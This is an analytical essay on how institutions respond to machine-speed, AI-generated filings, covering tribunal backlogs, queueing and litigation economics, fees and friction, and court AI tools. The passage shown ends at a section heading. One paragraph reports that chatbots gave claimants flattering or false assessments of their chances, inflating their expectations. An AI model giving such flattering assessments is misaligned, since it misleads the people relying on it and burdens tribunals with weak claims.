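# How courts, hospitals and universities respond to machine-speed counterparties

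## What happens when one side of a procedure is automated

Courts, hospitals and universities do much of their work through procedures in which one person writes something, another reads it, and a decision follows. For example, a worker files a claim, a hospital asks an insurer for payment, or a student hands in an essay. The deadlines, fees and staffing for these exchanges date from when people had to do the work on both sides. Software can now do one side's work in minutes for very little money, while the other side often still works at human reading speed.

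Justice Adam Hatcher is president of the Fair Work Commission, the Australian national tribunal that hears unfair dismissal claims. In 2025, as an experiment, he told ChatGPT that he had lost his job, gave it a few basic facts and asked for advice. According to Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*, in less than ten minutes he had a form ready to file, a witness statement and an estimate that he might receive up to $40,000. Much of the witness statement was invented, and the claim had no reasonable prospect of success on the facts he had given. But in the speech where he described the experiment, which iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* quotes at length, Hatcher also said that a tool that lets a dismissed worker find out within minutes that the Commission exists, and how to apply to it, has to count as a win for access to justice.

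### Three kinds of automated counterparty

An automated counterparty is software, or a person relying on it, that deals with an institution as a litigant, insurer, applicant, author or student. Hatcher's imaginary worker is the most familiar kind, one who files documents with the institution. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes how the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many of the stories were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many submitters had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and sent in the output. Newspapers, legislators, courts and AI research conferences have since had the same problem.

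Other automated counterparties make decisions. A health insurer that uses an algorithm to refuse payment can issue the refusal far faster than hospital staff can write a challenge to it. Some software takes a person's place, by enrolling in a course or completing it under a student's name. The university may have no more essays to read than before, but a grade is supposed to certify something about a student, and it can't do that if no student did the work.

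A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. A cap on filings does not help a hospital with a stack of refusals, and marking essays faster does not help a university find out who wrote them.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one decision or reply takes. Throughput is the number of cases an institution can finish in a given period. A court that spends a year on every case has long latency, but if it receives 5,000 cases a year and closes as many, its throughput is sufficient and it doesn't fall behind. An office that answers each letter within an hour of opening it but can open only 20 a day falls behind when 25 a day arrive.

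Talk of "machine speed" suggests that latency is the problem, and in some places it is. On a stock exchange, a trader who reacts a fraction of a second sooner can get the better price. Few procedures in a court or university work like that. A dismissed worker in Australia has 21 days to apply to the Commission, and an application that took ten minutes to write has no advantage over one that took two weeks. What the ten minutes change is how many people apply. (Medicine is a partial exception, since a patient's condition can worsen while an insurer and a hospital exchange letters.)

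Until 2023, Australia's Fair Work Commission dealt with about 30,000 matters in a typical year. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) records 44,039 received in the first ten months of the financial year, to the end of April 2026. That was 36 short of the total for the whole previous year, itself a record. British employment tribunals show a similar pattern. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* puts the backlog of unresolved individual claims at 64,000 in March, up 55% in a year. Judges in both countries hold AI at least partly responsible. The totals alone can't show how much AI contributed, and the Commission's statement also mentions budget constraints and a heavy load of major cases.

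*Generative AI Spam Clogs the Paths to Justice*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that when text takes almost no effort to produce, the scarce resource is the human time to review it. Some of that scarcity is a choice. An essay from AI as Normal Technology identifies human involvement as the last bottleneck in legal work and attributes it to people's desire to have humans decide their cases. A society that wanted software to decide small claims could process more of them right away. Much of the disagreement over how institutions should respond is about whether society should want that.

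### How a queue turns volume into delay

When an institution can't process cases fast enough, the people who file them wait. The Commission aims to decide 90% of cases within 12 weeks but, according to Hatcher, it no longer meets that target. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why such delays can appear suddenly.

The simplest model has a single server, say one tribunal member who takes cases in the order they come. Cases arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per week. The member can finish *c* cases a week on average, though any one case may take much more or less time than the average. As long as *a* is smaller than *c*, the average time a case spends in the system, from arrival to decision, is

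1 / (*c* − *a*) weeks.

Once the queue has settled into a steady pattern, it must pass from *n* cases to *n* + 1 as often as it passes back, so the share of time with *n* + 1 cases in the system is *a*/*c* times the share with *n*. Summing over all values of *n* gives an average of *a*/(*c* − *a*) cases in the system. By Little's law, that average equals the arrival rate *a* multiplied by the average time each case stays, so the average stay is 1/(*c* − *a*).

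For a member with a capacity of 10 cases a week, the formula gives the following.

| Arrivals per week | Average number of cases in the system | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | half a week |
| 9 | 9 | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 weeks |
| 10.5 | no stable average | grows without end |

When filings rise from 8 to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, the average time quadruples. This happens because cases arrive in bunches, and the member cannot save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one. A member with plenty of spare capacity soon clears each bunch, but if spare capacity is small, the next bunch arrives before the last one is cleared.

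At 10.5 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by an average of half a case a week, or 26 cases a year. After a year, a new case has only about two and a half weeks of work ahead of it, but the backlog keeps growing until arrivals fall or capacity rises.

Automated filing may also reduce capacity by making each case take longer. Hatcher says the Commission now receives AI-generated appeal notices with many grounds, all of which it has to address, and that weak cases have become harder to identify and dispose of quickly. In the model, if arrivals stay at 8 cases a week and capacity drops from 10 to 9, the average time doubles from half a week to a week. One extra case a week, with capacity still at 10, would have the same effect.

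Real tribunals have many members, as well as staff who settle disputes by telephone, and some applicants give up when the wait is long. These factors make delays less severe than the table shows, so it is not a forecast for any actual court. They have much less effect on the general pattern, in which delay rises steeply as the last spare capacity is used up.

### Cost as a filter

The queue model takes arrivals as given, but the decision to file helps explain why they rise. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) sets out the usual starting point in the economics of law, which is that a person sues when the cost of suing is less than the expected benefit. The cost includes time and energy as well as fees. In the simplest case, the expected benefit is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the claim.

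Suppose it costs $1,000 to prepare and file a claim. One worker has a 2% chance of winning $10,000. Filing would bring him $200 on average, so he doesn't file. Another has a 90% chance of winning $500. Filing would bring her $450 on average, so she doesn't file either. If software cuts the cost to $50, both file. The tribunal then receives one claim that is nearly hopeless and one that is likely to succeed, and the two may be equally well written.

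The old cost of pursuing a claim was never a test of merit. If it was $1,000, nobody would pursue a $500 claim even if they were certain to win, while a $10,000 claim was worth pursuing with any chance of winning above 10%. Bebchuk and Chang (1994), in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, make the point formally for the American system, in which each side pays its own expenses. When costs are small relative to the amount at stake, plaintiffs bring some suits that they themselves think undeserving, because the court might err in their favor, and when costs are relatively large, they hold back some deserving suits. The cost that lets in all the deserving claims and no others depends on the stake, so no single cost is right for claims of every size. If a borderline claim has an even chance in court, for example, the right cost is half the amount in dispute.

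There are probably many sound claims that people never bring. In Shavell's example, 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour comes to $5,000, which rules out smaller claims however good they are. According to Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, such barriers keep people from pursuing most of their legal claims. In Australia, Monash Lens' *An 'AI legal team' has won its first case* places most of the community in a "missing middle", with incomes too high for legal aid and too low for a private lawyer.

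Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* compares two decisions from August 2026 that show both sorts of claim reaching the same tribunal. Greg Baker, a casual lecturer in computing, won a ruling that Macquarie University should treat him as a part-time employee. Sadnan Khan, a former employee of the supermarket chain Aldi, lost an unfair dismissal claim because he was three days short of the six months' service the law requires, and the tribunal ordered him to pay $1,230 towards Aldi's costs. Both represented themselves using AI-drafted material. In *Macquarie IT lecturer wins Fair Work case using AI*, Baker told the magazine Information Age that the case would never have happened without AI, because it was ChatGPT that alerted him to the possibility. But he is not a typical applicant, since he pays US$200 a month for the software and knows how to make AI agents check their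 own work.

Baker's account suggests that a chatbot can change people's beliefs about their chance of success as well as make it easier to file. The simple rule leaves this out, although people act on the chance they believe they have. Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) summarizes research ordered by the Commission, which found that about 40% of surveyed applicants used AI to prepare or manage their case. AI had lowered administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that used to make some people give up before filing. It had also assessed applicants' prospects, and flattering or false answers could raise their expectations. If the worker with the 2% chance comes to believe that it is 30%, he expects $3,000 from his claim and would file even if filing were as hard as it was before AI.

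A weak claim can also make money without reaching a hearing. An employer that would have to spend $2,000 to defend itself may prefer to settle for a few hundred dollars. The worker would lose money on that settlement if filing cost $1,000, but would profit if it cost $50.

More filing could be good or bad for society. Shavell argues that private incentives can produce too many suits or too few. Plaintiffs ignore the costs their suits impose on the defendant and the state, which may lead to too many suits. But they also ignore how the threat of suits makes other people take care, which may lead to too few. In one of his examples, accidents cause losses of $1,000 each, and a $10 precaution would cut the risk of one from 10% to 1%. Suing costs the victim $3,000, so nobody sues, nobody takes the precaution, and the expected loss is $100. If victims did sue, the total expected cost, including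 $2,000 for each defense, would be only $70. If suing cost $50 instead of $3,000, victims would sue, and the total would be about $40. Cheaper filing is clearly beneficial in this example, but it would be clearly harmful if no precaution could have prevented the accidents.

Outside the courts, readers could once learn something about a writer from the effort put into the writing. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers placed a high value on customized job applications before large language models arrived, but not afterwards. They then simulated a labor market in which written applications carry no information about ability. Compared with the market before large language models, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These results are simulated, not observed, but they suggest that an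 institution can get worse at selecting applicants even if it receives no more applications than before. The number of applications depends on the rules. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines the platform Freelancer, which caps how many applications a worker may submit, and warns that volume could grow much more in markets where applying is less constrained.

### Insulation, adaptation and rule redesign

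Institutions have responded, or could respond, in three broad ways. Insulation means keeping the institution's human pace and limiting what automated counterparties can send it or do in it, as Clarkesworld did when it closed submissions. Adaptation means changing the institution's own tools, staffing or deadlines so that it can keep up. Arbel, for example, argues that the legal system should use AI to scale up its own process. Rule redesign means changing a procedure so that being faster or sending more brings no advantage. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) develops a related idea for hiring, in which an employer admits the strongest candidates on qualifications and work history alone and keeps a second route, based on what applicants submit, for some of those who would fail that test.

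## The case for keeping institutions at a human pace

People who favor insulation argue that some of the time a procedure takes is useful for more than producing a decision, and that an institution that speeds up to match its counterparties may lose benefits its rules never mention. A month between a claim and a hearing gives the employer time to reply, the worker time to reconsider a claim he filed in anger, and the judge time to notice that her first impression was wrong.

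### What the time is for

The older version of the argument comes from political theory, and Scheuerman's *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002) traces it to Montesquieu. Liberal thinkers since then have held that a legislature deserves its authority only if it takes its time and hears a wide range of opinion. Alexander Hamilton wrote in the *Federalist Papers* that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit," and he wanted speed from the president instead. Scheuerman worries that as economic and social life accelerates, power shifts to the branch that can act fastest. His *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) counts courts, like legislatures, among the slow institutions.

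The LSE essay *Lies are fast, truth is slow* (2017) extends the idea to universities. It describes the separation of powers as also "a separation of times". Finance, the media, parliaments and universities work to different timetables, and the differences act as a check. On this view, a university that worked at the speed of the news would be less able to correct it.

Most cases in a tribunal or a benefits office involve two parties and little public debate, so the argument about hearing many voices carries over only partly. It matters more there that each side can answer the other and gets reasons for the result. This is at issue in a current American dispute over the Board of Immigration Appeals, a part of the Justice Department that decides tens of thousands of cases a year, according to the Brennan Center (2026). In February 2026 the department issued an interim rule on the board's procedures.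 *CGRS Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR* (Center for Gender & Refugee Studies, 2026) opposes the rule as unlawful. The department argued, in part, that people might wait years for the board, which would only affirm the first decision in the vast majority of cases.

A group of former appellate immigration judges (2026) replied that the department's statistics were misleading or perhaps entirely false. They also said that affirming a decision has value in itself, because even when they rejected a party's arguments, their written decisions showed that someone had heard those arguments and explained why the law led to the result. The judges were defending their own former work. Their letter is evidence of what judges believe they provide, but it can't establish whether the people who lost felt heard.

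### Friction as a design choice

Engineers have reached a similar position from a very different starting point. Ohm and Frankle, in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), begin with a stock exchange called IEX, which sends all its communication with traders through 38 miles of coiled fiber-optic cable. The coil delays every message by 350 microseconds. IEX built it to take away the speed advantage of high-frequency traders. (Those traders say that IEX is the unfair one.)

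Ohm and Frankle define a desirably inefficient system as one that uses more time, energy or space than it needs for a basic problem, in order to solve a related "enhanced" problem. Software can measure success at the basic problem, which for email is delivering the message intact. The enhanced problem is to deliver wanted email and block spam, and only a person can say which is which. Economists have objected that this is an efficient solution to a different problem. Ohm and Frankle anticipate that objection and answer that programmers recognize the pattern by its contrast with the faster solution.

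The distinction between basic and enhanced problems fits a court quite well. A court's basic problem is to rule on each claim, which software could do in seconds. Its enhanced problem is to make rulings that are right and that the losing side has reason to accept. A critic who measures only the time to a ruling ignores the enhanced problem and will find the hearing inefficient.

Another advantage of delay is that regulators can adjust it. Ohm and Frankle imagine a rule that makes facial recognition services wait an hour before returning a name, so that a predator at a playground can't use one to win a child's trust. They call this putting the server on Mars. A regulator could lengthen the delay by moving the server to Neptune, or shorten it by moving the server to the Moon. They add that the approach would not solve every problem.

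Frischmann and Benesch (2023) write in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* that the push to remove friction from digital life has "hidden social costs that affect basic human capabilities and society." One remedy they propose is a short delay before a social media post appears. Their title refers to an American legal doctrine under which the government may regulate when, where and how people speak, as long as the rules don't depend on what they say. A court that limits the length or number of filings can defend its limits the same way, since it doesn't have to decide in advance whose claims deserve attention.

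Friction is only useful as a filter if it burdens unwanted users more than wanted ones. A 1992 proposal to fight spam, which Ohm and Frankle discuss, would make the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each email, so the burden would grow with the number sent. Suppose each puzzle takes ten seconds. Someone who sends 20 emails a day uses 200 seconds of computer time and probably never notices, while a spammer sending ten million needs more than three years of it.

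A waiting period won't reduce a flood of spam, because ten million emails can all wait for an hour at the same time, so the delay barely hinders the spammer. It may still make a person think again before sending an angry message. Long forms are worse, because a chatbot fills them in at once, so they mainly hold back tired people who don't have one. Much of the friction that institutions relied on in the past came from delays and forms like these.

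| Instrument | What it is meant to filter out | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Claims worth less to the filer than the fee | Stops sound small claims, and people who lack the cash |
| Cap on items per person, such as a submission quota | Bulk submission | People can file under several names |
| Personal appearance, including supervised examinations | Software acting in a person's place | Hard on people who are ill, far away or at work |
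| Duty to disclose AI use | Text that nobody has checked | Depends on honesty |
| Waiting period | Hasty filings and hasty decisions | Costs software nothing, and urgent cases a great deal |

People also find ways around friction. WhatsApp added restrictions to slow the spread of false news, and policymakers cited them as a best practice. *Fact and Friction*, a study by legal and technical scholars, confirmed many of the company's claims about how the restrictions worked, but also found many ways to circumvent them.

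### What overloaded appeals courts did

None of this shows that people decide worse when they have less time. Judges have long suspected that they do, and Judge Harry Edwards wrote in the 1980s that bigger dockets meant less time for difficult cases and more mistakes. But when caseloads grow, the mix of cases usually changes too, so a falling rate of successful appeals might only mean that more people are bringing weak ones.

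*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang 2011) studies a surge in federal court appeals that followed a change at the Board of Immigration Appeals. In February 2002 the US Attorney General, John Ashcroft, promised to clear the board's backlog of about 56,000 cases. In March the board extended a streamlined procedure to most of its work, allowing one member, instead of the usual three, to uphold a decision without an opinion. The board's output doubled almost immediately. The share of people who appealed to the federal courts also rose sharply, because more decisions upheld deportation and over half were summary orders with no explanation.

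Most of these appeals went to two regional federal appeals courts, the Second Circuit (which includes New York) and the Ninth (which covers the western states). Their caseloads jumped by more than 40%, while the other circuits saw little change. Congress had created no new appellate judgeships since 1990.

Huang studied civil appeals in the same courts, such as contract, injury and copyright disputes, rather than the immigration cases. Immigration appeals go directly from the board to the appeals courts, so the flood could not have affected the civil cases while they were in the trial courts. He compared the change in reversal rates in the two flooded courts with the change in nine others between late 1997 and late 2005. He counted as a reversal any result that undid at least part of the trial court's ruling. He left out criminal and prisoner cases because changes in the law during those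 years would have distorted the comparison.

From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil rulings and the Ninth about 13%. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, the surge had lowered each rate by about four percentage points, so that roughly nine of every 100 appeals in the Ninth Circuit succeeded where 13 would have. The drop was slightly larger, between 4.5 and 5 points, in cases where every party had a lawyer, so a change in the number of self-represented litigants doesn't explain it.

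An earlier crisis provided a second test. By 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats were empty because the Senate would not confirm new judges. Reversals fell as the seats emptied and recovered quickly after the Senate filled four of them. Politics is unlikely to explain both the fall and the recovery, since the departures and the appointments each raised the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

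This is good evidence that workload changed outcomes, although only two courts received the flood of cases, which makes it hard to know how precise the estimates are. It is weaker evidence that the outcomes got worse, because Huang has no independent measure of which trial rulings were wrong, and he points out that reversing less often might be sensible. Judge Calvert Magruder once said that appeals judges have a better chance of being right than trial judges mainly because "we have more time for reflection and study." When they lose that time, they may make fewer mistakes by trusting the judge who ran the trial. Judge Ruggero Aldisert raised the less flattering possibility that judges affirm because it is quicker than writing the carefully researched opinion a reversal requires.

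Huang can't tell these apart. His data don't identify individual judges, and the change may have come from clerks, staff attorneys or the way the courts routed their cases. He also warns against applying his numbers to other surges, since cases differ in how much work they take. Whichever explanation is right, a person appealing a copyright ruling in 2004 had a lower chance of success because of thousands of unrelated deportation cases. The surge began when an agency tried to save time by deciding faster and explaining less, which moved much of the work to the courts.

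### What hurried patent examiners did

The US Patent Office provides a more direct test because it sets the number of hours each examiner gets per application, based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Frakes and Wasserman used this rule in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). Each promotion to a higher grade cuts the hours by 10 to 15%, so an examiner who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 ends up with about half the time for the same sort of application.

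Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their careers, using more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner with his or her own earlier record, which removes the effect of some examiners being more generous than others. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners were not just receiving better inventions. Some promotions and pay raises don't change the allotted hours, which helped them separate the effect of having less time from the other effects of seniority.

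As examiners got less time, they searched less for earlier inventions and issued fewer rejections for obviousness, which are especially slow to write because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents and explain why combining them would have been obvious. Their grant rates also rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, or roughly 15 to 28%, from pay grade GS-7 to GS-14, with years of experience held constant.

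Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners' grant rates jumped at promotions that cut their time for review, while additional years of experience seemed, if anything, to lower the rates. Experience had seemed the likelier explanation for higher grant rates because, as Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014) notes, Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. But those examiners also tend to have less time.

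One way to judge whether the additional patents were bad is to check what happened to the same inventions at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application. After American examiners were given less time, the patents they granted were less likely to have also been granted by those offices. This is a reasonable but indirect proxy, and the conclusion that examiners are granting invalid patents also depends on the assumption that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average.

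Some people in the patent world reject the claim that the patent office grants too many patents. When Frakes and Wasserman briefed congressional staff on a plan to give examiners more time, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) quoted a complaint that their paper was "infected with the 'bad patents' premise," which the speaker thought had greatly damaged the patent system. The same critic called their conclusions about examination time "seemingly innocuous." That objection does not affect the finding that examiners with less time grant more patents.

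When officials are short of time, the direction of their errors depends on which decision the rules make easier to justify. An American patent examiner who can't state a reason for refusal is supposed to grant the patent, and writing up a grant takes much less work. An appeals court can likewise avoid writing a long opinion by affirming. In both places, people short of time moved toward the easier decision. If an office could refuse applications without giving reasons but had to explain every approval, the same pressure would probably produce more refusals. An institution that receives a flood of AI-written filings will therefore make its default decision more often.

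Frakes and Wasserman have since proposed giving patent examiners more time, limiting repeat applications for the same invention, and changing the patent office's fees to reduce its financial incentive to grant patents. The limit on repeat applications is a form of insulation, and it helps free time for the longer examinations. A tribunal member who works 40 hours a week and spends four hours on each case can decide ten cases a week. If 12 arrive each week, she can keep spending four hours on each only by letting the backlog grow by two a week or finding a way to keep two cases out. Otherwise, she has to cut her time to three hours and 20 minutes per case.

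### Attention and waiting

Both studies concern the time people spend working on a case. Neither shows any benefit from the time a case spends waiting, which is much longer in most institutions. According to Frakes and Wasserman, a patent application may take several years, but the examiner works on it for only 19 hours on average. With enough examiners, the patent office could cut almost all of the wait without shortening the examination.

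Scheuerman doubts that good deliberation has to be slow, which weakens any defense of slowness in general. When Hamilton was writing, representatives had to travel far to meet and letters took weeks, so a debate among many people was bound to be slow. Today huge numbers of people can exchange views almost instantly, although Scheuerman concedes that it is hard to keep such exchanges thoughtful. Similarly, a tribunal that receives a document by email instead of waiting two weeks for the post still has as much time to read it.

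Waiting also does harm. A worker who wins back pay after a year has had to live without it in the meantime, and witnesses forget things. The party that already holds the money can often afford to wait, and may offer a low settlement to someone who can't. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* accepts that public deliberation and judicial control take time, but says a sluggish response to a pandemic would amount to a crime. The LSE essay is sympathetic to slowness but warns that it can be authoritarian too, through stagnation and the weight of tradition.

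People going through the same kind of procedure sometimes disagree about how long it should take. A person appealing a deportation order may welcome another year in the country, while someone detained during an appeal may want a quick decision. A single rule on the procedure's length will suit one of them badly.

Insulating institutions from machine speed is defensible when it protects the time a judge or examiner spends on each case and the time each party needs to reply. It does not justify a backlog. To protect that time when filings double, an institution has to limit filings or hire more people, and if it limits filings, it has to decide who gets turned away.

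### Whom friction deters

The usual objection to fees and forms is that they deter poor people before they deter frivolous ones. The two workers from the earlier example can each prepare a claim with software for $50. His claim is nearly hopeless and worth $200 on average. Hers is a strong claim for $500, worth $450 on average. A fee of $160 raises the total cost of filing to $210, so only she files, as the tribunal wants. But this assumes that she has $210 to spend. If she lost her job last week and doesn't have the money, the fee stops her too. And he will still file if a chatbot has convinced him that his claim is worth more than $210.

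From 2013, Britain's employment tribunals charged claimants up to £1,200 in fees to take a case such as unfair dismissal to a full hearing. The number of claims fell by roughly two-thirds and stayed down. The fees were meant partly to discourage weak claims, but when the UK Supreme Court struck them down in 2017, in a case brought by the trade union UNISON, it noted that the proportion of claims that succeeded had fallen. Claims over small sums had fallen more than claims over large ones. The success rate isn't a perfect measure of merit, because in 2014 the government also began requiring people to contact a conciliation service before filing, which may have settled some strong claims early. Still, the success rate should have risen if the fees had mainly removed hopeless cases.

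Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), studied the closure of US Social Security Administration offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications from the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, so the missing applicants were more likely than average to have qualified. The effects were largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey.

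Defenders of friction reply that an institution can charge a fee and waive it for people who can't pay. In principle, the worker with the $500 claim could then file for nothing while the fee still discouraged people who could afford it. But Britain had fee waivers for people on low incomes the whole time, and claims collapsed anyway, partly because many people earned too much for a full waiver and too little to risk several hundred pounds on a small claim. The Supreme Court also pointed out that nobody sensible pays a large fee to recover a modest sum, even if they have the money. A waiver based on income doesn't solve that problem, so the fee would also have to depend on the amount in dispute.

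Applying for a fee waiver also takes effort, and the people who most need one may be the least able to prove it. An institution can reduce this problem by automatically granting waivers to anyone who already receives an income-tested benefit. Waivers also allow software to file claims without a fee on behalf of people who are exempt. A cap on claims per person would prevent some of this with little effect on ordinary claimants, who rarely have more than one or two claims.

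Assistance can sort claims in a way that fees can't. An adviser who spends 20 minutes with each of the two workers can help one fill in the form and tell the other that he will almost certainly lose. The disability offices offered this kind of help, and its value became clear when the offices closed and people went without benefits. Advice takes staff time, which overloaded institutions have little of. But 20 minutes of it can save the hours a tribunal would spend on a hopeless claim, as long as the claimant believes the adviser over the chatbot.

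## The case for institutions automating their own side

Supporters of adaptation start with the people an institution shuts out when it limits filings to protect its pace. Many people were already shut out before chatbots existed. Arbel cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year. State courts, by comparison, handle around 100 million cases. Legal aid offices, which represent poor people for free, turn down 1.8 million people a year for lack of money. If software brings even a small part of those problems to court, much of the added volume will be work that courts exist to do.

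Arbel thinks litigation could plausibly double. Hiring more judges would be the simplest answer, but he doubts that anyone will pay for enough of them. American civil legal aid has about $2.7 billion a year and the federal courts have $9.4 billion, so moving all the legal aid money to the courts would raise their budget by no more than 30%. In China, caseloads have already grown much faster than staffing. Its courts have about 30 times as many cases as in 1978 but only three times as many judges, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025).

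Courts that get neither money nor better tools tend to protect themselves by changing the law. Arbel calls the rules they adjust "legal thermostats". In 2013, for example, the US Supreme Court made it harder for workers to prove that an employer had retaliated against them for complaining about discrimination. It said, among other reasons, that an easier test might bring frivolous claims and drain the resources of employers, agencies and courts. A worker who can finally afford to sue because of software may therefore have a narrower right to sue over. Arbel also expects some thermostats to stop working. Courts dismiss complaints that don't state a plausible case, but this partly tests how well someone writes, and software can help everybody write well.

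### Four minutes per case

Staff in some high-volume courts have almost no time to think about each case, so the argument that a human pace allows for thought doesn't hold there. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded, and only 6% of defendants in this court's debt cases respond. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them in bulk. A staff attorney has about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

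Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue on, should have prevented any judgment. In another 10%, the plaintiff should have received less money, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment. Of the 92 cases that the researchers drew from the pool of requests, six had major defects, but the court had not turned down any of the 92.

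These defendants benefit little from the court's human pace. Asking debt buyers to slow down won't help them either, since AI may let those companies file more lawsuits. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who works on the Los Angeles project, wants courts to have their own AI tools. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) reports his view that a court can build such tools, which few have the technical staff to do, or open its systems to private companies. Those companies face rules on who may give legal advice and some 14,000 local court jurisdictions that share no standard technology. Engstrom is hopeful but uncertain, and the subtitle of Engstrom and Sela (2025), in *AI and Access to Justice*, leaves open whether AI will change high-volume courts at all.

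### How much judgment to hand over

"Automating the court" can mean anything from adding a search box to letting software issue orders. The options differ mainly in how much of the judging the software does.

| Option | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Summary or check | Finds and condenses what is in the file | Weighs the evidence and decides |
| Triage | Sorts or groups the cases | Decides each case, in the order or group the software proposed |
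| Draft decision | Writes a proposed ruling | Edits and signs it |
| Automatic decision | Issues the decision | Hears the case if someone objects |

The same scale applies to software that reviews research papers, an insurer's automated refusals and the tools an employment tribunal might use. Errors get harder to notice further down the table. A judge can still check a poor summary against the document, but nobody at the court looks at an automatic order unless the person who receives it complains.

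### Summaries and checks

Arbel would start with dull uses. A court's filing system could label "exhibit 182A" as the sale agreement for a particular house, or a judge could ask whether a brief mentions a meeting in Switzerland instead of guessing which keywords to search for. He compares the software to a diligent lawyer of middling ability, and says judges should check any fact that matters, as they do with a clerk's work. (He was describing the models of 2024.)

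The Los Angeles tool, the Default Assistant, has checking built into its design. It first turns the scanned filings into text. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the few pages most likely to be relevant, and a language model picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement. A program then looks for each quotation in the original filing and discards any it can't find. The model uses what is left to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied" to the attorney, who makes the decision, and links its explanation to highlighted lines in the file.

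To test the tool, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave half of them access to it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes for each. Students with the tool judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time. The tool helped most when students had to search through many pages. For example, students with the tool made 62% fewer errors on the item about the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt.

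The test provides less evidence about the worst mistakes, because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Students working alone caught eight of these and students with the tool caught nine. The unaided students were also much stricter than the real court had been, perhaps because they had an explicit checklist and more than twice as much time. The court may therefore be able to make some of the improvement without AI, by using a checklist and spending six more minutes on each review. The people who ran the test also built the tool, and court staff have not yet tried it under the same conditions.

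More direct evidence may come from the same courthouse, where Stanford University (2026) has announced trials of AI error checks, referrals to legal help and redesigned notices in real eviction cases. The court has also paid roughly $300,000 for Learned Hand, an AI tool for judges. In Daily Journal's *Not if, but when* (2026), Judge Lawrence Riff describes it as a complement to judges and clerks. Courts usually buy such tools before there is evidence that they work. Tashea (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology*, found that rigorous evaluations remain scarce after two decades of investment.

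### Triage

Brazil has gone further than most countries in adopting AI in its courts because of its caseload. Ferrari and colleagues report about 83.8 million active cases in 2023. Only around 12% of cases settle. A judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day, which leaves less than an hour for each even if the judge does nothing else. AI was easier for Brazilian courts to adopt because 97% of new cases already arrived electronically by 2021.

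In 2019 Brazil's Supreme Court introduced VICTOR, software that sorts appeals. The court hears a constitutional appeal only if it raises a question that matters beyond the parties, and VICTOR was trained to identify 28 questions that the court had already found to meet that test. When the classification is uncertain, VICTOR returns "inconclusive", and a civil servant makes the final determination in every case.

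The Superior Court of Justice uses Athos to group appeals that raise the same legal question, so that it can settle them all with one binding ruling. Staff used Athos for 40% of the recurring questions that the court formally recognized in 2020 and 2021. By the middle of 2021, more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts without reaching the Superior Court. The federal government's lawyers filed 11.2% fewer appeals there than in the same period a year earlier.

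These numbers compare two pandemic years and have no control group. It is also hard to separate the software's effect from that of the binding rulings. A lawyer who drops an appeal because the court has already rejected the same argument is responding to the precedent, and Athos only helped the court find a good case in which to set it. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped draft the country's current rules on judicial AI, so she knows the system well but isn't a disinterested observer.

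After the diesel emissions scandal, thousands of car owners sued manufacturers in German courts. Their law firms filed long pleadings that differed in a few details, such as the engine type. At the higher regional court in Stuttgart, a software assistant called OLGA extracts those details and groups the appeals so that a judge can deal with similar ones together. If OLGA puts an appeal in the wrong group, for example because it misses a different engine type, and nobody notices, the car owner may get a decision that fits someone else's claim.

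### Draft decisions

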